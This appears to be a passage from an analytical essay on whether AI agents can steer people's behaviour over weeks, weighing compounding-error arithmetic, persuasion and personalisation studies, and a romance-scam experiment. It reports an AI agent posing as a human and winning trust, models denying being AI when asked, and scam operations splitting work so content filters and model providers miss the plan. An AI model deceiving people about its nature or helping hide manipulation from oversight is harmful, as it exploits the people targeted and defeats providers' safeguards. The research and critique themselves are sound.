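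The calculation is also too strict because it treats every step as essential. A volunteer may come without the reminder, and the group might accept less than perfect attendance. If the volunteer has an 80% chance of coming each week, independently of the other weeks, the chance of coming on all six Saturdays is 26%, but the chance of coming on at least four is 90%. Sustained steering requires a series of actions, but its definition doesn't require the series to be unbroken, a standard that most human organisers would fail.

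### One person or a thousand

How much a low success rate matters depends on whom the agent needs. If it succeeds with 2% of the people it tries, it will get about 20 regular helpers from 1,000 residents, which would be enough for most neighbourhood groups. Trying 114 residents gives it a 90% chance of succeeding with at least one. But if the clean-ups can't go ahead without the only key to the tool shed, and one particular neighbour has that key, the agent has a 2% chance of getting what it needs, however many other residents it recruits.

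An agent's repeated attempts to persuade the same neighbour aren't independent. By the second attempt the neighbour knows what the agent wants and has already said no, and by the tenth they have probably blocked it. The chance of success over ten attempts is therefore lower than the 18% it would be if each had an independent 2% chance.

The two camps disagree largely because they picture different cases. The sceptics' arithmetic is a weak objection when an agent can work with whoever responds, and is strongest when the agent must steer a specific official, engineer or relative. Recruiting 20 strangers would therefore be very weak evidence that an agent could steer a specific person.

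Approaching many people also raises the risk of a public complaint. The agent fails with 980 of the 1,000 residents, and if each of those has a one in 1,000 chance of complaining publicly, there is a 62% chance of at least one complaint. Other residents may read it and stop answering, including some the agent was succeeding with. A complaint about an honest invitation to pick up litter might lead only to an awkward thread on the neighbourhood forum, but it might end a covert campaign.

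### The best day and the worst day

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses "ceiling" for what a model can do and "floor" for what it does every time. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four closely related ones. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers gave the questions to 18 models.

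The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and with retries they could solve every family of question variants. When the researchers required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average for the same five models fell to 86%. Weaker models did far worse. The gap between a model's score with retries and its score when consistency was required ranged from about 8 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80 for the least, so a group that ran its agent on a cheap model to save money might find it much less reliable than its best answers suggest.

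Compounding can explain most of the drop among the top models. Four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right about 89% of the time. The same multiplication lowers success rates on long tasks, and here it does so across just four easy questions. The sceptics' worry about worst performance is therefore partly the same as their worry about compounding, and the overlap shouldn't be counted twice.

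The exam is also only a rough guide to steering. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it probably overstates how often models fail at easy things. Each question stands alone, so the exam doesn't test whether a model can remember an earlier conversation. 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little for writing text messages but would matter if the agent had to read a photograph of a muddy sign-in sheet.

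Failures of consistency also occur in plain text. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tests models on questions reworded without changing the answer. On a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the median model was right 49% of the time. It was right under every wording for only 19% of the questions, but under at least one wording for 77%. A volunteer won't use standard wording. "Can't do Sat, knee again" and "not sure about this weekend" may mean the same thing, but an agent that understands the first may respond to the second as if the volunteer were coming and send a map of the car park.

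The same results show that a single test can miss a model's ability as well as its unreliability. When someone rephrased the school mathematics problems it had failed, the median model could solve 64% of them. The persuasion trials report averages over thousands of conversations rather than a model's best ones, but an average can conceal a few disastrous conversations.

A single bad mistake matters more in steering than in an exam. Miscounting coffee mugs in an exam loses one mark and doesn't affect the next question, but a cheerful reminder that arrives on the day of a family funeral could end the volunteer's interest in the whole project. Human organisers also forget names and send tactless messages, and clean-ups still go ahead, so the agent's worst performance needs to be only about as good as theirs.

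### What would prove the sceptics wrong

An obvious objection is that AI systems are getting better at joining the parts. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 could not do it, but they also reported that the length of tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the exam within six months. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about the million lines of surrounding code, arguing that AI now writes much of such code. It gives the example of Claude Code, which wrote about 90% of its own software.

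The sceptics' own arithmetic strengthens this reply. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% lifts the chance of completing all 30 steps from 4% to 21%, which would still look like failure in a trial. Raising the rate from 95% to 99% lifts that chance to 74%. If steering depends on a long chain of steps, agents could fail at it for years and then become fairly good at it within one or two generations of models. A failed trial this year would therefore be weak evidence about what agents could do next year.

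Narayanan and Kapoor also think that some activities contain error that no amount of skill or better engineering can remove, and that people already perform close to the limit this sets. In *AI as Normal Technology* they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform people working with AI at forecasting or persuasion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts this among the predictions that events have refuted or soon will. AI's victory over elite debaters suggests that human persuaders were further from the limit than *AI as Normal Technology* implies, but it doesn't settle the prediction, because the debaters worked without AI help. For steering, the more important limit may be how predictable one person's life is over six weeks, since persuasion can't undo events such as a volunteer breaking an ankle.

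The sceptics' arithmetic allows for about 20 successes in every 1,000 attempts, so a single success would not refute them. It would count heavily against them if one system, without being rescued by its developers, repeatedly got people chosen in advance by someone else to carry out a series of acts, and did so far more often than an ordinary invitation did. If a sceptic expects a 2% success rate with such people, the agent should succeed with about two out of 100. Ten or more successes would occur by luck in fewer than one in 10,000 trials of that size. If the success rate also held up from the third week to the sixth, instead of shrinking as the multiplication predicts, the argument from compounding would be much weaker.

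Sceptics should say before such a trial how many weeks of success would persuade them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes how, after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, some critics decided that chess had only needed brute force and that real intelligence would require Go or language. A sceptic who asked for twelve Saturdays after the system had succeeded on six would likewise be raising the standard after it was met, unless they had said beforehand that six weeks was too short.

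## The case that people and ordinary software can join the parts

People who hold the third view can accept the sceptics' doubts about what an AI system can do by itself, because they expect the neighbourhood group and ordinary software to combine persuasion, profiling and access to resources. If the model only has to write good messages, its success in persuasion trials matters a great deal, and much more than its weakness on long tasks.

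The sceptics' arithmetic supports this view, because a repair improves the odds just as much when a person makes it as when the agent does. If 5% of each volunteer's 30 steps go wrong, 24 volunteers will produce about 36 failures over the six weeks, or six a week. A coordinator who fixed nine in ten of them in time would handle five or six small problems a week, such as a forgotten lift. With 2,000 residents there would be about 500 failures a week, too many for one unpaid coordinator, so relying on people for repairs would take far more labour in a town than in a small group.

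The main evidence for this view comes from organised crime. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) studied romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend or court a stranger by text message for weeks or months and then lead them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers interviewed people who had worked in these scams, then ran an experiment in which an AI agent and a human each texted the same participants for a week. A successful scam fits the definition of sustained steering well, because the victim keeps up a daily conversation, moves to another messaging app, and makes a small investment and then larger ones, all toward a goal they would never have chosen.

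### How the scams divide the work

Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 had held low-level jobs, and most of them had survived human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and took notes instead of recording the interviews. They spoke only to people who were physically safe, so they probably heard less from workers still inside the compounds.

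They divide the scam into three stages, called hook, line and sinker. In the hook, workers message large numbers of strangers, ask about their lives and finances, and drop anyone who seems poor, doubtful or slow to reply. In the line, they build trust through daily conversation. In the sinker, the victim pays money into a platform that the criminals control, sees fake profits and is pressured to pay in more.

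Low-level workers handle the hook and the line. They made up 87% of the staff in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, and the other 13% handled the sinker, management, money laundering and technology. In their summary, Gressel and colleagues give 87% as the share of scam labour in general, but the figure comes from that one division, and others may be organised differently.

The organisation supplies most of what a single worker lacks. New recruits follow playbooks when writing to victims, so they need no experience. Quotas and team leaders keep them working toward the goal. Once a victim trusts the worker, somebody more senior takes over the account. In the researchers' coding of the interviews, 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers. One worker only kept victims interested until the relationship seemed stable, and had no idea how the money was stolen.

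This is strong evidence for a general version of the third view. An organisation can steer a victim for months even though most of the people in contact with the victim could not have planned or finished the scheme alone. If a frightened recruit with a script can do one of these jobs, a language model might be able to do it too.

The selection of victims also explains how the scams can work despite a low success rate. The operators don't need any particular person, so they spend their effort on those who respond. The scams therefore provide little evidence about steering someone chosen in advance.

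### What AI does inside the operations

From late 2024 into 2025 the researchers added questions about AI to their interviews, and all 34 insiders interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to improve the tone of their messages, translate them and draft replies. To draft a reply, a worker pasted in the conversation so far, then copied the answer back to the victim. The worker provides the conversation history, decides when to write and judges the draft, while the model writes the text.

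Attempts to automate more of the work were less common. Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described any, such as generating varied opening messages or having one worker run several chats at once. The researchers received no reports of AI handling the whole trust-building stage or a complete scam.

Insiders said cost was the main barrier to full automation, because forced labour was cheaper than paying for a model. In *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, a report for Wired, Greenberg (2026) quotes Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, as saying that the syndicates also collect ransoms for some of their workers. The lack of full automation is therefore weak evidence that AI can't do the work. The people with the most to gain had apparently not tried it, so there is no evidence here that AI can do the work either.

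The operations reserve the sinker for senior staff. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this stage calls for improvisation, close attention to the victim's emotions and quick answers to resistance, and that a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. The restriction also excludes ordinary workers, so it shows how much the stage matters to the operations but is weak evidence that AI in particular isn't good enough for it.

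The third view doesn't depend on automating the sinker stage. If software took over every conversation in the Myanmar division's hook and line stages, about 39 of its 300 people would remain. That is the largest possible cut in staff, because somebody would have to run the software, and the division would need more senior staff if more victims reached the last stage. Still, a much smaller operation would be harder to find. Erin West, a former California prosecutor who leads an anti-scam organisation, told Wired that scammers who no longer needed compounds could work from a two-bedroom apartment.

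However, the interviews don't show how much AI has added. The scams were already taking large sums before language models became the main writing tool in 2024, and the researchers had no comparison of takings with and without AI. An operation that was already steering people when it adopted ChatGPT is mostly evidence that organisations can steer people.

### A week of texting with an AI partner

The experiment tested whether an AI agent could handle the trust-building stage without a human copying and pasting. Gressel and colleagues recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its contacts, using four for a pilot and the other 32 for the main study. They told participants the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to text two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was human and the other was the AI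 agent, but participants believed both were human.

Both partners followed seven-day plans based on real scam material, though the researchers allowed only friendly conversation, with no romance, links or calls. An ethics board approved the deception. The researchers monitored the chats for signs of distress and told participants the truth at the end.

People would have recognized a plain chatbot because it answers instantly and never writes first. The researchers therefore built a scaffold that gave the agent an agenda each morning, along with the most recent messages and summaries of earlier days. It also delayed the agent's replies, made them look more like casual texts and kept the agent offline at night. After a long silence, a timer prompted a language model to judge whether the person would welcome another message. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the agent's messages,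 while OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries and replaced Claude during outages.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. Ten people had withdrawn by then, leaving 22 for the analysis. Of these, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's. Greenberg reports that participants' average trust rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.78 for the AI and 3.31 for the human. A difference that large would occur about seven times in 1,000 if participants trusted both partners equally (p = 0.007). Only one participant had worked out unaided that one partner was an AI.

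The agent made mistakes that the sceptics would expect to hurt its chances. It forgot one participant's name and at times introduced itself again, but participants accepted a simple excuse. This suggests that a chain of steps with a real person is less likely to fail than multiplying the success rates of the steps implies. However, participants may have been patient because they thought they were texting a human, who could easily forget a name. They might not have been as patient with a partner they knew to be software.

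The experiment also partly addresses the objection that researchers tested the components on different people. The same 22 people got to know the agent, came to trust it and received its request. But access to resources played no part, since the agent spent no money and hired nobody.

The table shows who supplied each of the six connecting functions in the scam operations and in the experiment.

| Function | Scam operations | Seven-day experiment |
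|---|---|---|
| Keeping the goal | Playbooks, quotas and team leaders | Researchers' plan, loaded by software each day |
| Remembering | Saved chats, which workers paste into ChatGPT | Stored messages and summaries written by a model |
| Knowing the person's current state | Workers | Models |
| Choosing the next step | Playbooks, workers and managers | Researchers' plan for topics and the final request; models for each reply |
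| Checking whether the act took place | Senior staff, who control the investment platform | Researchers |
| Recovering from mistakes | Workers and team leaders | Mainly the conversation model |

### How much the compliance result proves

The headline comparison, 46% against 18%, is much less certain than it looks. The percentages represent ten and four people out of 22. Gressel and colleagues call the AI's compliance rate significantly higher, but they report a statistical test only for the trust scores.

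Because every participant received both requests, the right test compares each person's two responses. The evidence about which partner was more effective comes only from people who installed one partner's app but not the other's. If the partner made no difference, each of these people would be equally likely to have complied with the AI or the human. The p-value is the chance, on that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction.

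Ten and four compliers are compatible with five different splits, depending on how many people complied with both requests:

| Complied with both | Only with the AI | Only with the human | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

In the top row, for example, the p-value is the probability that six coin tosses all come up the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 0.03. The result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the AI. That is possible because some people may install whatever anyone suggests. If the two decisions were unrelated, about two people would have complied with both, and the p-value would be about 0.11.

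The published data don't show which row is correct. The *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (2026), in which Gressel and colleagues describe the code and data they released, covers their tests of content filters but not the week of conversations. They withheld the agent's code and instructions because criminals could use them, but publishing the number of people who complied with both requests wouldn't identify anyone.

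The requests also differed. The AI asked participants to try a productivity app that it pretended to have worked on, while the human suggested a puzzle game. Trying an app to help a friend is a different favour from downloading a game, and some people don't like puzzles. The researchers told Wired that two identical requests would have made participants suspicious. They could have kept the requests different but swapped the apps for half of the participants, so that each partner requested each app equally often. Because they didn't, nobody can separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the app.

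The human partners were also weaker competition for the AI than real scammers would be. They came from the university and had six hours of training over two days. Greenberg reports that the researchers describe the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but in their paper they describe trained beginners and acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and far more desperate reasons to succeed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether AI outperforms an experienced scammer.

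The AI also had more contact with participants, who sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. People may have written to it more because they liked it, or liked it more because it was nearly always available and got back in touch after a silence. In the persuasion trials against elite debaters, most of the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies. The timer may similarly explain part of the AI's advantage here, which would fit the third view, since a timer is ordinary software. However, the study tested only the complete agent, so it's unclear how much each part contributed.

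The trust result is firmer but also has limits. The AI scored clearly higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004), but the gap was less certain on reliability (p = 0.076), which includes whether the person would expect the partner to keep a promise. A volunteer waiting for a lift to the park cares more about reliability than warmth. The averages also don't show whether the participants who trusted the AI most were the ones who installed its app.

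The withdrawals barely affect the comparison between partners, because anyone who left the study left both, but they do affect the estimate of how often such an agent would succeed. If the ten people who withdrew count as refusals, compliance falls to 31% for the AI and 13% for the human. Gressel and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to lack of time or interest rather than harm, but an agent trying to steer someone fails if that person loses interest. If 31% of the remaining people dropped out every week, only about 11% would be left after six weeks. The dropout rate may be lower in ordinary life, where a person can reply for two minutes instead of spending half an hour a day on two strangers, or it may be higher, because the participants were paid to finish.

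These criticisms weaken the claim that AI beats humans more than they weaken the third view, which requires only that the AI be good enough, and ten people did what it asked. But the study had no group that received the request without a week of conversation beforehand, so nobody knows how many of the ten would have done the same for a polite stranger on the first day. The participants also knew they were in a study, and the AI made its request on the last day, while mentioning that the study was ending. Some may have installed the app because it seemed to be part of what they had signed up for.

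The experiment establishes that an agent built from 2025 models and fairly simple software could keep up a false identity with educated adults for a week and win more of their trust than briefly trained people did. That is well short of sustained steering, because the agent asked for only one act, after one week. A much larger trial would be needed to settle the compliance question, and a longer one to test whether the trust would last a month.

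### Newer models and their safeguards

The researchers ran the experiment in early 2025, with two models that are now old. Newer models may be better at keeping a conversation consistent, but their developers have had time to make them refuse. Anthropic told Wired that it no longer offers its model from the study, that its rules forbid scams and impersonating a human, and that it has since added systems to detect fraud. It also tests each new model on simulated romance scams before release. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, responded appropriately throughout 97% of those conversations.

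The researchers replied that the 97% probably describes complete scams, including the request for money, whereas their agent only made friends. If they are right, the figure is weak evidence about an operation that uses AI for the friendly weeks and a person for the theft. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the general method of the company's multi-turn safety tests. Staff write a description of a user's aims and tactics, another Claude model plays that user, and the company scores whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout the conversation. Such a test can catch a model that helps with an obvious fraud, but it is much harder to write a rule against friendly, attentive conversation.

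The researchers also checked whether models would admit to being AI. In the original study, they gave three models the agent's instructions and put five simple questions or challenges to each, 20 times apiece. No model admitted it. By July 2026 they had repeated the check on newer models, and Greenberg reports that the results were more mixed. Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 admitted it when told that using AI to deceive people was unethical and that they should confess. A lonely person who has begun to wonder is more likely to simply ask whether they are talking to an AI or a bot. When asked that, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of conversations and Claude never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted it in either case.

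Software that screens messages did no better. Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance conversations in the style of the hook and line stages, and ran them through filters from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Human experts checked only 40% of the conversations. One filter flagged nearly a fifth of them, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking a friendly joke for harassment. Meta's filter, by contrast, caught 98% of invented tax scams, which contain open threats. The filters probably missed the romance scams because each message was harmless by itself, and the harm lay in a plan that wasn't in the text they screened.

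Dividing the work makes up for the model's weaknesses and also helps hide the operation from the company that provides the model. That company sees only friendly conversation, because the operator keeps the goal, the choice of victim and the final request elsewhere. A system that did everything itself would leave much more evidence in one place.

### Whether the AI or its operators do the steering

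A sceptic can object that the third view answers a different question. Employers, political parties and fraudsters have long directed people's conduct for months at a time, and we attribute that to them rather than to their telephones. If people choose the target, write the plan and fix the mistakes, AI is one of their tools, and the finding is that organised people can steer others more cheaply than before.

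That objection works well for the scam operations. A worker who pastes a conversation into ChatGPT and copies back the answer is still joining most of the parts. Without ChatGPT, the syndicate would still steer victims, though its workers would write worse Portuguese.

The experiment is harder to classify because the AI system carried out a week of influence that the researchers had designed. For seven days the agent decided what to reply, whether to write again after a silence and how to explain its slips, without a person approving each message. The scaffold is part of the agent, so what the scaffold did counts as the AI system's work. But the researchers had chosen the goal, the topics for each day, the excuse for the request and the day to make it. The plan followed a set schedule rather than adapting to the participant.

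Supplying the plan matters more here than supplying the goal, because whoever writes the plan has to know in advance what will work. Scam syndicates have playbooks refined on many victims, and the organisers of a Saturday clean-up know roughly why people don't come. An operator with an unusual goal and no playbook would have to leave the planning to the model, and the sceptics' doubts would then apply again in full.

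To test how far a model can run an influence campaign by itself, Anthropic put models in a simulated world of social media platforms and told them to run campaigns lasting several weeks. They faced account bans, posting limits and sometimes a change of objective halfway through. Anthropic used a version of Claude Opus 5 with reduced safety training because the ordinary version refused. In the hardest setting, this version's median score was 23.5 out of 32 for a campaign to suppress votes and 26 for one to inflame social divisions. Anthropic concluded that the model "would require substantial human direction" for many steps of a real campaign.

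That conclusion is reassuring about the risk of this model acting alone, but less so about the risk of a political group or government using it, because their staff can provide the direction. The scores also measure how well the model carried out its tasks in a simulation, so they don't show that a real campaign of this kind would change what anyone did.

The clearest way to tell who is steering is to see who changes the plan when the person does something unexpected. Suppose the volunteer hurts a knee on the second Saturday and says they can no longer bend down. If the coordinator reads the message and tells the agent to offer a place at the sign-in table, the neighbourhood group is steering and the agent is writing the group's letters. If the agent thinks of the table, asks the organiser for the place and notices the following week that the volunteer has come back, the AI system is steering,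 even though the group chose the goal. In the seven-day experiment, the agent never had to change its plan, so the experiment couldn't show whether it was able to.

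## Whether knowing a person makes persuasion stronger

An agent would need to know about a volunteer's bad knee to think of offering them a seat at the sign-in table because of it. We might naturally expect such knowledge to make an agent's arguments more convincing too, and much of the worry about AI influence assumes that it does. Researchers have tested this by giving AI persuaders facts about the people they talk to. These experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether persuasion and profiling add up, because they apply both to the same participants.

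### What an AI system can find out

Software could work out a good deal about people before chatbots were common. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) lists programs that estimate personality from Facebook likes, the wording of posts, profile pictures, card spending and phone sensors. The park agent would have few of these records, but it could read the volunteer's public posts and ask the volunteer questions.

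Asking people for information can work even when they want to withhold it. Gausen calls AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets from players in the AI Security Institute's deception games, but gave no success rates in the talk, so the size of the advantage is unclear. People also reveal a secret in a game more easily than they reveal a debt or a diagnosis.

AI systems seem to be worse at hiding what they know. *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (Center for Autonomy at UT Austin, 2025) describes a game in which one AI player tries to guess a secret word from clues given by other AI players, who try not to give it away. The guesser got the word about 87% of the time, partly because the others revealed too much. An agent with the same weakness might accidentally reveal that it had looked up the volunteer's running club.

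### What adding up would mean

Suppose researchers divide residents into four groups and measure how many points each group's opinion of park clean-ups moves on a 100-point scale. The numbers are invented.

| | Plain message | Persuasive message |
|---|---|---|
| Without a profile | 0 | 8 |
| With a profile | 1 | 9 or 15 |

Suppose persuasion alone moves opinion by 8 points, and a profile with a plain message moves it by 1. If both together move it by 9, their effects add. If they move it by 15, the extra 6 points (15 − 8 − 1) are the interaction effect. If they move it by only 5, the interaction effect is −4, and the profile has made the persuasion less effective.

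The personalisation effect is the extra persuasion gained by tailoring a message, compared with the best untailored one. If the best untailored message has an effect of 8 points and the tailored one has an effect of 9 or 15, the personalisation effect is 1 or 7 points. A study that leaves out the untailored persuasive message can't measure this difference, and may attribute all 9 or 15 points to tailoring.

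*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that an analysis of three experiments on political candidates by Lin and colleagues identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. But a fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot did not personalise, and found no significant difference.

### Why the studies disagree

The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Compared with a human opponent who lacked this information, GPT-4 with it had 81% higher odds of increasing the participant's agreement with its position.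 Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Dividing one result by the other gives an increase of about 49% in GPT-4's odds from having the six facts. Human opponents did slightly worse with the same facts than without them, though that too could be chance. If the separate effects of using GPT-4 and of having the facts had combined with no interaction, the odds for GPT-4 with the facts would have been about 3% above those for a human without them, instead of 81%. The interaction looks large, but the 81% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%.

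Personalisation had a far smaller effect in the much larger British trials. Hackenburg and colleagues tried adding personal information to the model's instructions, training the model on personalised conversations, and training a second model to choose replies that suited the person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, about a fifth of what the facts-and-evidence prompt added. Two smaller projects found no clear gain over generic messages. They are reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025).

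The results may conflict because the untailored AI was weaker in the debates. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't supply the many facts that worked best in the British trials. Knowing the person may help more when a message has to be short. That would benefit the park agent, which sends text messages. Neither experiment was designed to test this idea.

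Matz and colleagues also report gains, but mostly from comparing messages that fitted a person's own personality or values with messages that fitted someone else's, such as an iPhone ad for "reserved and quiet" people shown to an extravert. If the extravert prefers the ad written for extraverts, that may be because it is good or because the mismatched ad is bad. Their last study compared tailored ads with generic ones, but they got the generic ads by simply asking for a short ad and didn't try to find the best one.

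Tailoring a message badly seems to be worse than not tailoring it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Messages tailored to the wrong person consistently did worse than generic ones, and messages tailored to the right person beat generic ones in only one study. If a correct profile added 1 point and a wrong one subtracted 3 (invented numbers), an agent would have to be right more than three quarters of the time to gain from tailoring.

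The kind of information may also matter. In a published response, Teeny and Matz warned against treating Hackenburg and Margetts's result as proof that AI can't make tailored persuasion work. They argue that tailoring to someone's age or party shouldn't help if the person cares little about them, and that personality and moral values are better targets. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that their result was not conclusive and said it might be a lower bound. That was a fair concession in 2024, but the later British trials also gave the AI each participant's own explanation of their opinion, which they surely cared about, and the gain from tailoring was still below one point.

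More information about a person can also be harder to use. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a fuller personality profile in early tests, it referred to each trait separately instead of combining them, so the researchers tailored each ad to a single trait. They used a 2023 model, and newer ones may handle a full profile better.

Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Matz and colleagues mainly asked people how persuasive they found a message. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also used such ratings, and found that people rated real political ads higher when the ads matched their openness to new experiences. When Matz and colleagues showed each participant only one version of an ad or speech, a good match still raised its rating but had no clear effect on how much people said they would pay or donate. Similarly, a volunteer may like a tailored invitation but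 not turn up.

The evidence suggests that personalisation has a small effect on opinions when the untailored message is already strong. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews the dispute, also notes that large studies found little benefit from adding personalisation to strong generic prompts. An agent can persuade without a profile, which supports the view that existing AI capabilities are enough to steer people for weeks. But people who hold that view can't assume that good profiling will make an agent much more persuasive.

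### When tailoring gets in the way

Yazan and colleagues combined tailoring with a warm tone in an experiment with four groups. The 407 British participants read about a fictional city at risk of flooding, where experts wanted to set money aside in case a new flood barrier went wrong. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. It used the same arguments with everyone, but for some participants it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis.

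Tailoring and warmth each made the assistant about 7 points less effective at lowering confidence in the experts when used alone. If the two losses had added up, the warm and tailored assistant would have done about 14 points worse than the plain one. It did only 3 or 4 points worse, a gap small enough to be chance. The interaction was therefore large and positive, at about 11 points, but the plain assistant still had the best score, so a strong interaction does not mean that two components are worth combining.

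The loss may come from clumsy tailoring. The assistant said it was drawing on the participant's background, and its analogies added nothing about the budget. Tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and the separate losses were no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for length and readability. Decisions hardly differed between the groups. In each group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

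In all of these experiments, researchers fixed what the AI was arguing for or selling, so the profile could change only how it made its case. The park agent can also change its request. If it knows about the knee, it can offer the sign-in table instead of finding a better argument for bending down. Yazan and colleagues cite other research in which explanations matching people's own criteria for a decision won more agreement in two of three tasks. The persuasion trials are therefore good evidence that tailored wording adds little, but weak evidence about tailored requests, which may be the main use of a profile in steering.

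### Memory as the profile

Over six weeks, an agent would learn about the volunteer mainly from their conversations. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that learns this way in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. For one group, the chatbot had summaries of each person's earlier conversations. For another, it had profiles based on a long survey, and for the rest it had no personal information.

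People in both personalised groups reported taking less of the chatbot's advice after the first day than people in the third group. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may seem intrusive if it appears to know someone before they have built any rapport. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember. The researchers acknowledge that its instructions to personalise may account for the difference. They estimate that the survey group had closed roughly half of the gap by day five.

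Memory may have helped the chatbot profile people more than it helped it persuade them. People in every group revealed more about themselves each day, but the amount rose about 60% faster when the chatbot remembered them. In a final task about unusual uses for a household object, the memory group also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions, but no more of the impossible ones. Both findings are exploratory, and with so many comparisons, a few results would probably look significant by chance.

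If the finding about disclosure holds up, an agent with memory would know more about the volunteer each week partly because it remembered the week before. But this chatbot gave advice without a set goal, so the experiment can't show whether memory helps an agent move someone toward one. The agent in the seven-day texting experiment had a memory and a final request to make, but the researchers didn't compare it with a version without memory.

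### Reading how a person is responding

Some facts about a person, such as a bad knee, may hold for months, but a volunteer's willingness can change during one conversation, and an agent that adapts has to detect that change. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can do this. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and the UK talked to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In most groups the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or helpful. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then read each conversation and the first rating, and estimated the second.

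The models' estimated changes had a rank correlation of 0.36 to 0.44 with the real ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the model ranked every participant correctly. That is clearly better than guessing, but the estimates were still far off for individuals. Participants' beliefs moved up or down by 15.7 points on average, so always predicting no change would have given an average error of 15.7 points. The models' average errors ranged from 14.3 to 16.6 points, and only GPT-4o beat the no-change prediction by more than half a point.

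Knowing the person didn't consistently help here either. Adding each participant's demographics and personality scores improved one model's estimates a little and hardly changed those of the other three. This may partly explain why tailoring adds so little to persuasion, since a persuader can't make much use of a profile if it can't tell how that kind of person will respond.

Tools for spotting manipulation were even worse at predicting how far beliefs moved. Shen and colleagues tried nine scores from earlier research, and eight had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the change. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.14. These weak correlations are consistent with the earlier manipulation trials by Akbulut and colleagues. A company that screens conversations for manipulative cues could therefore miss the conversations that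 change beliefs most.

The four models were older and had no special training for the task. The scoring model in the British opinion trials did have such training. Using it to choose replies added 2.3 points for openly available models, but only about 0.6 for models that AI companies had already trained heavily. Even a rough forecast can help an agent choose what to say next, because the agent only has to rank its options better than chance.

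Steering someone for weeks would take a series of correct forecasts. If real and estimated changes in belief both follow a bell curve, correlations like those Shen and colleagues found mean that a model comparing two conversations would correctly pick the one with the larger rise in belief about 62% to 65% of the time. Suppose the park agent is equally good at judging whether the volunteer has become more or less keen since the previous Saturday. Over six Saturdays it would make five such judgements, and even at 65% accuracy, its chance of getting all five right is about 12%. The models were also given each person's starting belief as an exact number, which the park agent would not have.

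Such mistakes can compound. An agent that reads politeness as enthusiasm may ask the volunteer to bring a friend too early, then treat the excuse as a scheduling problem and suggest another date. The agent will correct some of its errors using the sign-in sheet, and it can ask the volunteer how things are going. But polite people tend to say that everything is fine, and the sheet doesn't show whether someone came reluctantly or enjoyed the morning.

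## Whether influence lasts and grows with repeated contact

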